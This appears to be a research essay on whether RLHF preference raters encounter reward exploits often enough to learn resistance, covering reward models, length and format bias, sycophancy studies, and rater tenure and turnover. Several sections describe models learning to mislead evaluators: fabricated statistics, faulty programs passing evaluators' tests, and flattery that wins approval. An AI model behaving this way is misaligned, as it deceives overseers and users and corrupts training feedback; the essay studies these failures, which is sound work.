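# Whether individual preference raters see exploits often enough to learn to resist them

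## What preference raters do and what it would mean for them to adapt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters, are usually paid contractors. Their main task is the preference comparison, in which they read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is best. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. But raters sometimes approve of answers that don't deserve it, and because RLHF rewards whatever they approve of, the model can drift towards answers that win approval without being good. One possible safeguard is that raters might learn from experience to recognize such answers.

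### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard procedure goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training methods the company then used for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could follow requests, so it could write answers worth comparing.

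In an invented example, someone asks the model why a loaf of bread did not rise. Answer A confidently claims, in six paragraphs with headings, that the dough needed more salt to feed the yeast. Answer B suggests in two sentences that the yeast was dead. B is the better answer because salt slows yeast down. The rater, who does not bake and has other items waiting, picks A.

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter from a textbook on RLHF, describes raters comparing two answers on five-point scales with a tie in the middle or on eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Developers often reduce the rating to a win for one answer before training on it. On either scale, raters judge the answers relative to each other, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

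The rater's choice then joins a dataset of many other choices, on which the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the classic version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

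P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices raters made. The choices don't include the raters' reasons, so the mistaken verdict on the bread counts as much as a sound one. Over thousands of comparisons, mistakes that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out, but when most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns their error as if it were a sign of quality.

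In the last step the developers train the original model to score well. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No human looks at these answers: OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, then ran this last step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the full textbook, gives the usual goal as

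maximize: expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the model's answers have moved (the KL divergence) and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. A model that chases the score without restraint will find answers that the reward model overrates.

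Developers can then run another training round, in which they collect new comparisons on the new model's answers, update the reward model and train again. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the comparison and training steps "can be iterated continuously", though most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds. Developers also prefer comparisons on answers from the current family of models, because models differ in how they write. The answers a rater sees therefore change as the model changes, and they depend partly on what raters approved in earlier rounds.

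### How much training still relies on human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one source of training signal among several. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. To check a task, a program might run software tests or compare the final answer with a known one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, because a model can more easily find exploitable flaws in a learned reward model. Open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to check this way. AI models can also make the comparisons. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

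The largest developers still use people. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through outside platforms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes human-preference data in its description of the model's post-training. These companies have not published how much weight they give to human comparisons relative to AI ones, though Lambert reports that frontier laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

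Smaller and more open projects often don't collect new comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) use the same two existing human preference datasets, mixed with synthetic safety data. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), "RLHF" means training against a reward model that someone else had built, with no new human labels. Anything raters have learned since the original labeling can't affect this kind of training, so whether raters adapt matters mainly where a developer keeps buying new comparisons.

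### Exploits, encounters and adaptation

An exploit is a recurring feature of answers that raises raters' approval without improving the quality they are supposed to judge. Length, flattery, a confident tone and tidy formatting can all be exploits. Whether a feature counts as one depends on the instructions. Headings, for example, are a fair reason to prefer an answer when the task is to judge readability, but a poor one when the task is to judge accuracy. Exploits can arise without any intent on the model's part, because training strengthens whatever raised the score.

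An encounter is one comparison in which the exploit is present, whether or not the rater notices it. The bread question was an encounter. It becomes a corrected encounter only if the rater later learns that the confident, well-organized answer misled them, or would have if they had picked it. A weekly accuracy score would not be enough, because the rater could not tell from it which answers were wrong or what made them attractive. Corrected encounters can be much rarer than encounters. If a rater makes 2,000 comparisons, an exploit appears in one of every twenty, and somebody explains the mistake in one of every fifty of those, the rater has had 100 encounters, two of them corrected.

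A false approval is a judgment that a wrong answer is right, or that the worse of two answers is better. From here on, adaptation means a lasting fall in a rater's false approvals of an exploit without a matching rise in rejections of good answers. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a rater must approve or reject each of 100 bad answers that carry an exploit and 100 good answers. The numbers below are invented.

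| | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Later, with adaptation | 30 | 88 | 158 |
| Later, with blanket distrust | 30 | 60 | 130 |

In both later cases, the rater wrongly approves half as many bad answers as before. The adapted rater rejects two more good answers than before but gets 28 more verdicts right overall. The distrustful rater rejects 30 more good answers and is right exactly as often as before. This blanket distrust, in which a rater rejects more answers of every sort, looks like progress on any test made up only of bad answers.

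Distrust also does little for training. Suppose a rater compares one good and one bad answer, picks whichever they would have approved alone, and guesses when they would have approved both or neither. If the two verdicts are independent, the rater chooses correctly 65% of the time at the start, 79% after adapting and 65% after becoming distrustful. A comparison records only a difference between answers, so a rater who has become equally harsh on both gives the reward model no better data than before. Distrust can even make the data worse if it attaches to an outward feature such as length. A rater who has been misled by long answers and now marks all of them down will mislead the reward model in the opposite direction whenever the longer answer is better. A fair test of adaptation therefore needs good answers that share the exploit's outward form.

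A group's average score can improve without any rater learning. Imagine ten raters, five of whom approve 60 of the 100 bad answers and five of whom approve 30. If the company replaces the weaker five with people as good as the rest, the average falls from 45 to 30, though nobody has changed. Screening tests have the same effect before the work begins. Replacing raters may be an excellent policy, but it protects only against the faults that the selection catches, and it gives no reason to expect that the remaining raters will resist a new exploit. To show that raters adapt, a study has to follow the same people over time.

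Developers can also fix an exploit without involving the raters. The *Rufus-Air* recipe lowers the reward as answers get longer, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* includes a bonus for concise answers that meet a quality standard. Adjustments like these make the model less long-winded without changing the raters' preference for long-winded answers.

Rating for a long time might change raters in other ways too. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning was developed for fixed rewards, whereas human preferences change with experience. In the 2026 textbook, Lambert lists this as an open question for the field: "How does repetitive labeling of preference data shift one's preferences?" Lambert also lists whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and leaves both questions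 unanswered. The question about repetition is broader than the question of adaptation, because repetition could make a rater better or worse at noticing exploits, or simply accustom the rater to the way current models write.

### The argument for individual adaptation

The hopeful view has some intuitive force. Rating is paid, repeated work, and people often get better at work they repeat. For this to protect a model against exploits, however, five things have to hold:

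1. A rater meets the same exploit many times.
2. The rater finds out that it misled them.
3. Finding out produces lasting and selective resistance.
4. Fatigue and habit do not cancel the gain.
5. The resistance changes the training data before the exploit changes.

Seeing an exploit repeatedly gives a rater only the opportunity to learn. A rater who never finds out about the mistake may pick the confident answer a hundred times and come to favor it more. The list includes "selective" to exclude blanket distrust, and "lasting" to exclude the caution that follows a reprimand and fades within days. The premise about fatigue and habit concerns the net result, because a rater may have learned exactly what to look for and still stop looking late in a shift.

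The premise about timing concerns the training pipeline. Even if a rater adapted completely, the model could go uncorrected because the next version has picked up a different exploit, the developer is training on comparisons made before the rater adapted, or the other 39 raters on the project are still approving the old exploit.

The conclusion is weaker if any one of the five premises fails. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. They are not independent, however. A rater who stays in the job longer encounters an exploit more times but also has more time to form habits, so long service can support one premise while undermining another. The answer may also differ between exploits. Raters with the same employer and training might learn to resist a crude exploit that appears daily but never learn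 to resist a subtle one.

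## Exploits a rater can notice and exploits a rater cannot

Whether raters can learn from repeated encounters with an exploit depends on what they have to do to notice it. Sometimes they only need to read the two answers, but sometimes they have to look something up or work through an argument. In the worst case, the bad answer passes even when the rater checks it.

| Kind of exploit | Examples | What a rater needs in order to see it |
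|---|---|---|
| Surface exploit | Length, lists, bold type, emoji, flattery, a confident tone | Attention to the two answers |
| Buried exploit | Invented evidence, a subtle error of reasoning | Time, something to check against and enough knowledge to do it |
| Check-passing exploit | A program that works on simple tests and fails on harder ones | A better check than raters usually make, or news from outside |

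Whether a rater notices an exploit depends on what the rater knows and how much time they have. A baker would immediately spot the false claim that yeast feeds on salt, but someone who doesn't bake could easily miss it. A rater with an hour can also find problems that a rater with three minutes can't.

Repeated exposure alone could plausibly teach raters to notice surface exploits. If two answers make the same four points and one takes twice as many words, a rater who reads both can see the padding. After a few dozen such pairs, the rater may start looking for it, much as some heavy chatbot users come to recognize AI-written prose. Raters learn nothing from a buried exploit unless they check the claim, and then the correction comes from their own checking. For these exploits, how often raters have time to check therefore matters more than how many they encounter.

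Repeated encounters with an exploit that passes the rater's check could do harm. When the program passes, the rater would naturally conclude that it was good and that the check is reliable. Each encounter would then give the rater another reason to trust a check that doesn't work.

### Format, length and flattery

The best-measured surface exploits involve formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting features in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

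| Feature | Answers people preferred | Answers people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Contains bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Contains a link | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people favor all of these features except links and emoji, and that GPT-4 as a judge usually favors them more strongly than people do. But the human figures show only an association, so a longer answer may have won because it had more content.

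In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time while keeping the rest roughly the same. They tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12). In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models, however, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

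Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more easily when nothing else differs. If so, noticing had mixed effects, because isolating the feature made people like jargon less and lists more. The stronger preference for lists may be reasonable, because a list often makes an answer easier to use. But it means a rater can become fully aware of a feature without discounting it. The study can't show whether practice would have changed anyone's mind, since most participants could judge at most three pairs per feature.

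Flattery is harder to classify. Anyone can see that an answer opens by praising the question, but only a rater who knows that a belief is false can see that agreeing with it is a fault. People who do notice flattery often like it. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the responses of a sycophantic model, which told users what they wanted to hear, 9% higher in quality than those of one that did not. This preference sometimes has practical consequences, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering model update in 2025.

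Comparing alternatives doesn't reliably fix this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

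*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar tension between accuracy and approval. One version of a model was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pushed back on its answers to factual questions, this version was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the same model without special instructions. In conversations with real people, however, participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. Making the model more sycophantic than the default did not significantly raise its ratings.

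All of these participants judged replies to themselves, whereas a paid rater often judges replies to a stranger, and that distance might help. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. They did not test this. Even if they are right, a stranger who shares the misconception would make the same mistake, and seeing more agreeable answers would not correct it.

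### Knowing that long answers are overrated

Suppose a rater has learned that people overrate long answers. They then compare two answers on a subject they know little about, and one is twice as long as the other. They have reason to be suspicious of the longer answer, but they can't tell from that lesson alone whether it is padded or thorough.

How much raters should distrust length depends on the material. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared outputs of known quality levels, the longer output was better in 99.3% of pairs, but human judges picked the better output only 66.9% of the time. A rater who had learned to distrust length would have done far worse on that material than one who always picked the longer output. But in the clinical cases studied in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer without being better on the criteria that matter for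 patient safety.

Even researchers who control the answers struggle to tell a bias from a response to real quality, and a rater who sees a single pair has less evidence than they do. *JudgmentBench* brought 12 annotators back for 300 further judgments, which compared the original excellent output with a newly generated long one. It still could not separate a bias towards length from a response to quality, because the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed their quality in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), which covers the French government's model-comparison site, reports that voters may favor answers that are longer, more confident or fuller of emoji, and that this is hard to distinguish from what they really want.

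In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the longer answer is better in 55 and worse in 45.

| | Picks the longer answer when it is better (55 pairs) | Picks the longer answer when it is worse (45 pairs) | Correct picks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rater | 44 | 36 | 53 |
| Rater who knows that length is overrated | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| Rater who can judge the content | 45 | 10 | 80 |

The rater who knows about the bias now picks the longer answer 55 times instead of 80. That is exactly the right total, but they do not always pick it in the right cases. They fall for fewer bad long answers but also reject more good ones, and their accuracy drops slightly, so they have not adapted.

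The change would still help in one respect, by stopping the reward model from overvaluing length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, and a 55% preference to a gap of only 0.2. A well-chosen length penalty would do much the same, but it can't give a developer the judgment of the rater in the bottom row, who also picks the longer answer 55 times. A measure of how often raters prefer long answers would not distinguish between the two raters.

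### Errors that survive a rater's checks

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on the less visible exploits. The study used models with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so its error rates are not reliable estimates for current systems.

The study covered two tasks. In question answering, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated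 them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after RLHF. The 35 evaluators for question answering came from the freelancing site Upwork and had three minutes per question, with the passage available. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers had first used ten practice items to screen out people who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model, which removed 10 of the 45 recruits for question answering and 10 of the 20 for programming. A correct verdict on a question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, while a fully confident verdict on a program earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong.

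| Setup | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False approvals in programming rose by 18.3 percentage points after RLHF. The models had barely become more accurate in all three setups. The evaluators were still trying. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three setups, so the higher averages did not come from a few gullible people.

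The question-answering models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence. One argument about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator who approved it cited them as a reason. The arguments also became more consistent after RLHF. Earlier, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which evaluators caught easily.

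The programs came closer to a pure check-passing exploit. Before RLHF, a faulty program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. Afterwards, faulty programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One passed four and left the evaluator completely confident, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that problem. If the evaluator had drawn four tests at random from the full set, the chance of passing them all would have been about 0.5% (0.268⁴). The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. A few more tests of the same sort might not have helped, because the program failed on inputs the evaluator had not thought to try. The code after RLHF was also harder to follow, which made evaluators rely more on their tests, and it contained fewer of the mistakes they usually looked for first.

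The study is evidence that motivated people are vulnerable when they first meet these exploits, but it does not show whether they could have learned to resist them. Wen and colleagues monitored evaluators' verdicts during practice, but they do not describe telling anyone which verdicts were wrong, either then or later. Accuracy-based pay might have given evaluators a clue if they could see what each item had earned, but the paper does not say whether they could. It also does not report whether accuracy changed from earlier items to later ones. The whole human study took 150 hours, a little over three hours for each of the 45 evaluators.

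Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenge the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model could learn to give convincing answers but could hardly learn to give correct ones. When they reran the Chatbot Arena setup with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They also found that training had cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately to reflect realistic human evaluation.

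Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, but it weakens the finding about people less. The evaluators had the passages and still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers written after RLHF, whatever had caused the model to write them. The programming result is also limited because the researchers rewarded programs for passing simple tests. This more or less trained the model to produce an exploit that passes checks, so the study does not show whether one would emerge from human comparisons.

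### A comparison records which answer won and not why

A comparison doesn't record the rater's reasons, so even a rater who notices an exploit can't point it out. If the rater of the bread answers learns about yeast and switches to the short, correct answer, the new choice could equally reflect a preference for short answers. The reward model can learn that brevity wasn't the reason only from other comparisons, in which a long answer deserved to win and did.

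In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case of this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to any prompt containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1, in place of a human rater, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs only the winner mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the loser did. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of all answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79.4% of the time, so it wasn't favoring the word itself.

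The raters in this experiment made no mistake that experience could have corrected, because the answers they preferred really were better. A rater who noticed the constant talk of AI could have discouraged it only by choosing a worse answer, which would have given the reward model wrong training data about quality. Hahm and colleagues created the link between keyword and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether such links form in ordinary training. Even a weak link was enough to spread the keyword. When the answers containing it were only slightly better, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised its share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but selection did not raise the share when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

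A reward model can also learn a preference from very few comparisons. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing a list from a dataset, then added comparisons, 0.7% of the data, in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without it. The reward model's preference for lists in otherwise identical answers rose from 51% to 77.5%. The rest of the data contained no comparisons in which a list lost, so the effect should be weaker in a real dataset with mixed verdicts. Still, a few raters who consistently reward a format could sustain the model's preference for it after their colleagues have learned to ignore the format.

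Agreement with the user seems to have become such a taste in many existing reward models. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They also worked out when human choices produce this result. Let P be the chance that raters prefer a given agreeing reply to a given correction. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, it favors agreement on average when

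average of ln(P / (1 − P)) > 0

where the average runs over all pairings of an agreeing reply with a correction. The logarithm makes lopsided verdicts count for much more than narrow ones. To take an invented case, suppose ten agreeing replies each face the same correction. Nine are subtle and win narrowly, with P at 55%. The tenth is blatant flattery, and P is 5%. The average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10, or about −0.11, so the reward model favors the correction on average even though raters preferred agreement in nine pairs out of ten.

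Raters who learn to spot only blatant flattery could therefore do some good, but each of the nine subtle replies still scores higher than the correction. Gentle training would make the model agree less often overall. Stronger training concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, so it would teach the model to agree in the subtle way that raters had not learned to notice.

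## How long raters stay and how often they meet the same exploit

Practice can only help raters who meet the same exploit repeatedly, so it matters how long they stay with the work. Time with an employer can be very different from time on a project or on one kind of task. A rater might spend three years with one employer and work on a dozen projects, but compare model answers in only two of them. Only the time spent on those comparisons would expose the rater to the exploits that appear in them.

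*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of US data workers by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google's workers and contractors, describes a rater at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. She told interviewers that she had become good at judging a language model's answers for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance. Then her tasks changed without warning. She now does something different each day, and little of it draws on what she learned. She still works for the same employer, but she probably no longer sees most of the exploits she used to see.

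### Time with an employer

The study combined 15 interviews with a survey of 160 workers, carried out between April and July 2025. The median respondent had spent one year with their current employer, and 21% had stayed for more than three. The median working week was 29 paid hours.

The sample may not represent raters in general. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks, which tend to reach people who know their colleagues and care about working conditions. Nobody can weight the answers to match the whole workforce, because public data don't show how large it is. About four-fifths of respondents were employees rather than independent contractors, whereas platforms such as Scale AI's rely on contractors who pick up work task by task. The sample therefore probably overstates how continuous the work is.

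The respondents also worked for 28 vendors and did very different jobs. Some wrote content or checked material for safety. One, a search quality rater at Telus, does a kind of preference comparison, viewing two versions of Google's search results side by side, but years of that would teach a rater little about flattery from a chatbot.

Surveys of people currently in a job also undercount those who leave quickly. Suppose a company hires 100 raters every month, of whom 90 leave after one month and 10 stay for two years. Once its workforce reaches a steady size, the company has 330 raters, 240 of whom are on two-year stays. The median rater present has been there for seven and a half months, although the median recruit leaves after one. The survey's median of one year is therefore compatible with much shorter stays for the typical recruit. It also understates how long the respondents will stay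 in total, because they were still in the job when they answered.

The survey results hint at a core of workers who stay for years. If the workforce held steady in size and everyone were equally likely to leave in any given month, a median tenure of one year would mean that about 12.5% of workers had stayed for more than three years, but the survey found 21%. The higher share would fit a workforce in which many people leave early and those who remain become less likely to go. But a union's networks may also reach long-serving workers more easily, which would raise the share.

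Tenure also includes time without work. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and one former rater on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, was suspended for three months before a manager intervened. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. Access to work seems no steadier elsewhere. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, some recruited through personal contacts. The women named infrequent work among their main difficulties, and 71.4% of all respondents held two or more jobs.

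### How projects end

Much of this work comes in projects that a client can end at short notice. One large recent example is Musen, which the data company Mercor ran for Meta. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that more than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, and that their tasks included ranking the outputs of different models. The project had run for several months, with frequent pauses, and contractors had heard it would last until the end of the year. On 11 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*), they learned that it was ending because of "project scope changes". Mercor called Business Insider's information inaccurate without specifying what was wrong, and said it makes clear to contractors that the work is temporary.

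A rater's exposure can continue after a project ends. Mercor soon offered Musen's contractors places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One person who accepted said the tasks were the same. That rater probably kept encountering exploits much as before, even though a record of project lengths would show two short projects. Business Insider doesn't report how many people accepted. The pay cut of nearly a quarter presumably drove some away, most likely those with better options.

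Other raters move to quite different work. A writer who used the name Katya described her experience in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). She joined a Mercor project on which hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists for judging answers. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Mercor next offered her work assessing conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English, so anything she had begun to learn about checklists was of limited use there.

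Clients also move work between vendors. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini, and said that new suppliers would take over. After such a switch, the people judging the model's responses would have no experience of how it behaved, unless the new suppliers hired Appen's old workers. Google also cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of the company. A month later, Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors, though it told Silva that Meta's investment had no connection to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

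Some companies have cut general raters in favor of specialists. Business Insider reports that xAI eliminated more than 500 data labelers in September 2025 for this reason, and that Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors the following month. Specialists may well catch errors that generalists miss, but that improvement comes from hiring different people rather than from raters learning to resist exploits.

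Disputes and business failures interrupt the work too. Silva cites press reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers had lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers went on strike at Covalen in Dublin, which provides Meta with services that include AI training. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, September 2026) describes the reported dismissal of contractors who had used AI tools while reviewing ChatGPT prompts. Raters who leave the reading to an AI tool don't see the exploits themselves, so some who appear experienced may have seen fewer than their records suggest. Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the annotation company Sama, which had worked for both companies, was winding down and selling its assets in November 2026.

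These cases show that work can stop suddenly. They don't show how long a typical project lasts, because a closure that affects thousands of people is more likely to make the news than a project that runs quietly for two years. Vendors also have a reason to keep people. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), which draws on ten interviews with data workers in China and Australia, reports that companies value experienced workers because they are faster and need no further training, but that many leave because the pay is so poor. All ten interviewees were getting less work than before. Most did general labeling, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, so their experience may not apply to preference raters.

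### Counting encounters

A rater's expected number of encounters with an exploit is

encounters = hours × comparisons per hour × share of comparisons containing the exploit

The median working week in the survey was 29 hours. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited what it found, gives one published figure for speed. Comparisons took about ten minutes on average, or six an hour. The share of comparisons that contain the exploit has to be assumed. If it is 2%, the rater meets the exploit 29 × 6 × 0.02 ≈ 3.5 times a week, or 42 times in a 12-week project and 181 times in a year.

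| Change to the example | Encounters per week | In a 12-week project | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 42 | 181 |
| 10 hours of comparisons a week | 1.2 | 14 | 62 |
| 5 minutes per comparison | 7.0 | 84 | 362 |
| 30 minutes per comparison | 1.2 | 14 | 60 |
| Exploit in 0.2% of comparisons | 0.3 | 4 | 18 |
| Exploit in 10% of comparisons | 17 | 209 | 905 |

The yearly column is the least realistic, because it requires 52 weeks of the same kind of task. A rater who works on three 12-week projects in a year, only one of which involves comparisons, has 42 encounters instead of 181. The weekly hours are also generous, because the survey's 29 hours cover all paid work. A rater who spends half of them writing prompts or checking facts would have half the encounters.

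Raters who work faster see more exploits but have less time to notice them. Some raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey described limits of five minutes per task, and one had to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text in that time. Working at five minutes per task instead of WebGPT's ten would double a rater's encounters with an exploit, from 42 to 84. For a surface exploit such as padding, the extra encounters might make up for the lost time. But a rater would have to look up an invented statistic, and could easily learn less from 84 rushed encounters than from 42 slower ones. The work may also be slowing down, since Yang's interviewees said that the tasks left for people were harder and took longer. Raters would then have fewer encounters per hour but perhaps read more carefully in each.

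### What determines the share

The share of comparisons that contain the exploit can vary far more than a rater's hours or speed. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the winning answers in the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier. A rater who saw lists in that share of comparisons would see them about 68 times a week, though not every list is an exploit. At a share of 0.2%, the rater would go nearly three weeks, or about 500 comparisons, between encounters.

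How often a rater meets the same exploit also depends on how broadly one defines it. "Sounds more confident than it should" might describe one comparison in five, while "cites an economic study that does not exist" might describe one in a thousand. A rater could encounter the broad category hundreds of times and the narrow one hardly at all. Counting encounters can't show whether experience with the broad category helps a rater learn to resist the narrow one.

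How often raters encounter exploits also depends on how many answers they compare at a time. If 1% of a model's answers contain an exploit, independently of one another, a comparison of two answers has about a 2% chance of including at least one such answer. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which would raise the chance to between 3.9% and 8.6%. However, ranking more answers takes longer, and each answer may get less attention.

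Mixing models, by contrast, means raters see any one model's exploits less often. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a public dataset built from the answers of 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt. If every model appeared equally often, each would be in about 12% of the comparisons. An exploit found in a sixth of one model's answers, and in no other model's, would then appear in only 2% of comparisons. Raters who work on a single model would see its peculiarities much more often, but they would have fewer examples of how other models answer.

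The share also changes during training. As a successful exploit spreads, raters meet it more often, but both answers in a comparison may then contain it, which removes the useful contrast between them. Assume again that each answer contains the exploit independently of the other.

| Answers containing the exploit | Comparisons with at least one such answer | Comparisons with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
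| 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 19% | 18% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 9.5% |

When half of the answers flatter the user, a rater often sees a flattering answer next to a plain one and can choose the plain one. When 95% do, the rater sees flattery in almost every comparison but usually has to choose between two flattering answers. Seeing so much flattery might make it easier to recognize or make it seem normal, but either way the rater has few chances to vote against it. Raters can best act on what they have learned when an exploit is common enough to notice but many answers still don't use it.

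### A few heavy contributors and everyone else

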